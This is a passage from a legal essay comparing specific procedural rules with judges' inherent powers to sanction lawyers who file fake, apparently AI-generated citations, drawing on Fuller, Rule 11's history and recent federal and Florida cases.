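A specific rule is a worse choice than a general power when the right behaviour depends on circumstances that the rule's drafters cannot foresee. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who could not tell whether a train was coming should stop and, if necessary, get out of the car to look. The Court abandoned this as a general rule seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, because a train could appear while the driver was returning to his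 car, so getting out might be useless or even dangerous. A rule that told doctors exactly how to check an AI diagnosis could become just as unsuitable.

The duty to cite real cases does not have this problem, because it applied before computers and better AI will not make a fake case acceptable. The best way to check a citation may change, which is a reason for a rule to specify the result, as Florida does, and leave the method to the lawyer.

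Specific rules can also fail for reasons unrelated to technology. For its first 45 years, Rule 11 allowed sanctions only for bad faith, and judges rarely used it. In 1983 the drafters switched to a test of reasonableness and made sanctions mandatory. Critics complained that this discouraged novel arguments and produced too much litigation about sanctions. In 1993 the drafters softened the rule by adding the safe harbour and making sanctions optional again. They also excluded discovery motions, so the gap in *Johnson* came from an attempt to improve the rule.

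### Fair notice

*The Morality of Law* (1964), by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, is the classic account of why people need rules in advance. It describes a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex begins by deciding each dispute without general rules, and his subjects cannot find any pattern in his decisions. Later he keeps his rules secret, applies them to past conduct and changes them so often that nobody can follow them. Fuller concludes that law must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and that officials must follow it themselves.

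A general power does poorly on several of these tests. A lawyer cannot learn from the words "inherent power" how carefully she must check a citation. If a judge sets that standard after the lawyer has filed her brief, the judge applies a new requirement to past conduct.

Fuller offers a good reply. He thought lawmakers could sometimes make law clearer by adopting common-sense standards that people already use in ordinary life. Every lawyer knows without reading a rule that a cited case must exist, so Reeves could not fairly complain of surprise. The reply is weaker for a lawyer who checked that her cases existed but trusted an AI summary of what they decided. She may know that she must be accurate but not whether the court expects her to read every opinion in full.

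Specific rules can also fail Fuller's tests. A lawyer can face one disclosure duty in Dallas, another in Denver and none in Alexandria, so the rules are inconsistent even though each is clear. Florida's court improved notice partly by abolishing other courts' rules.

Kaplow also defends general powers on the ground that once a court has applied a standard and published its reasons, later readers can use the decision much as they would use a rule. Lawyers in northern Alabama can now read *Johnson* to learn what may happen if they file fake citations in a discovery motion. But a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, so the judge in a later case may disagree with Manasco.

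### Other arguments for and against general powers

The main advantage of a general power is that it can reach conduct that nobody thought to forbid. Florida's clause covers false citations, but not a lawyer who lies to the judge about where they came from. Manasco needed inherent power to reach that kind of deception in *Rivera*. The drawback is that judges can also loosen the limits on the power. Manasco made the power more useful but its limit less certain by treating extreme carelessness as equivalent to bad faith.

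Courts can also use general powers immediately. Manasco ruled ten weeks after the false citations came to light, while amending a federal rule could take years. A court that controls the rulemaking process can write a rule quickly, as happened in Florida, so slow rulemaking is a stronger argument for general powers in the federal system than elsewhere.

Many people who prefer general powers worry that a specific rule would tie the law to one technology. A rule about "generative AI" may soon cover nearly all office software, or miss whatever replaces generative AI. The Fifth Circuit's draft had this problem, but Florida's clause avoids it. The worry is therefore a good reason to leave AI out of a rule's wording, but a weaker reason to have no specific rule.

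Critics object that a judge who uses inherent power creates an offence and then punishes someone for it. American law normally forbids this in criminal cases. In *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), the Supreme Court held that federal judges could not try two newspaper editors for libelling the government, because Congress had not made it a crime. The same decision recognised a narrow exception for courts' inherent power, including the power to punish contempt without a statute.

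Judges write many procedural rules too, as defenders of inherent power can point out. Florida's justices, for example, drafted the citation clause that lower-court judges now enforce. But they wrote it before they knew whom it would affect, and it binds everyone equally. A judge using inherent power already knows who the offender is and may be angry about the wasted time. An appeal provides some protection, although appeals courts usually defer to the trial judge's choice of sanction.

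Uneven penalties are a less convincing objection to relying on inherent power. In Rodriguez's list, five lawyers each cited three fake cases, and their penalties varied widely even though all five matters arose under Rule 11. Florida's clause could produce the same variation, because it lists penalties from a reprimand to dismissal without explaining when each is appropriate. Whether they act under a rule or inherent power, courts could make penalties more consistent by publishing a usual range for first offences, repeated offences and attempts to mislead the judge.

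Courts also tend to use general powers after someone has suffered harm. In a case that Rodriguez cites, a Mississippi judge observed that a person can generate a fake brief with one click, but the court and the other side must check every line. The usual defense of sanctions is that penalizing one lawyer deters others. Raymond Brescia, another law professor, accepts that sanctions deter to some extent but argues that courts also need preventive measures, such as disclosure orders.

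The Tenth Circuit's certificate is a measure of this kind, because it reminds lawyers to check just before they file. Evidence that such reminders work is thin. A well-known 2012 paper claimed that people reported information more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Larger experiments failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of fabricated data. That research concerned honesty and the position of a signature, so a reminder could still help a lawyer who had forgotten to check, but courts should test this before assuming it.

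The hardest objection to answer is that a general power, when it works, reduces the pressure to repair the rule. Manasco punished the lawyers despite the gap, so nobody had to fix Rule 11(d) to reach them. More than a year later, the federal package of proposed amendments did not change the exclusion. But the Tenth Circuit adopted its rule nine months after using its existing authority in *Amarsingh*, which shows that judges can treat a general power as a temporary measure.

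Judges could make that more likely by reporting each gap to the people who can close it. Manasco had her order sent to the state bar, and she could also have sent it to the civil rules committee. The committee accepts suggestions from anyone, and Barksdale's was one page long.
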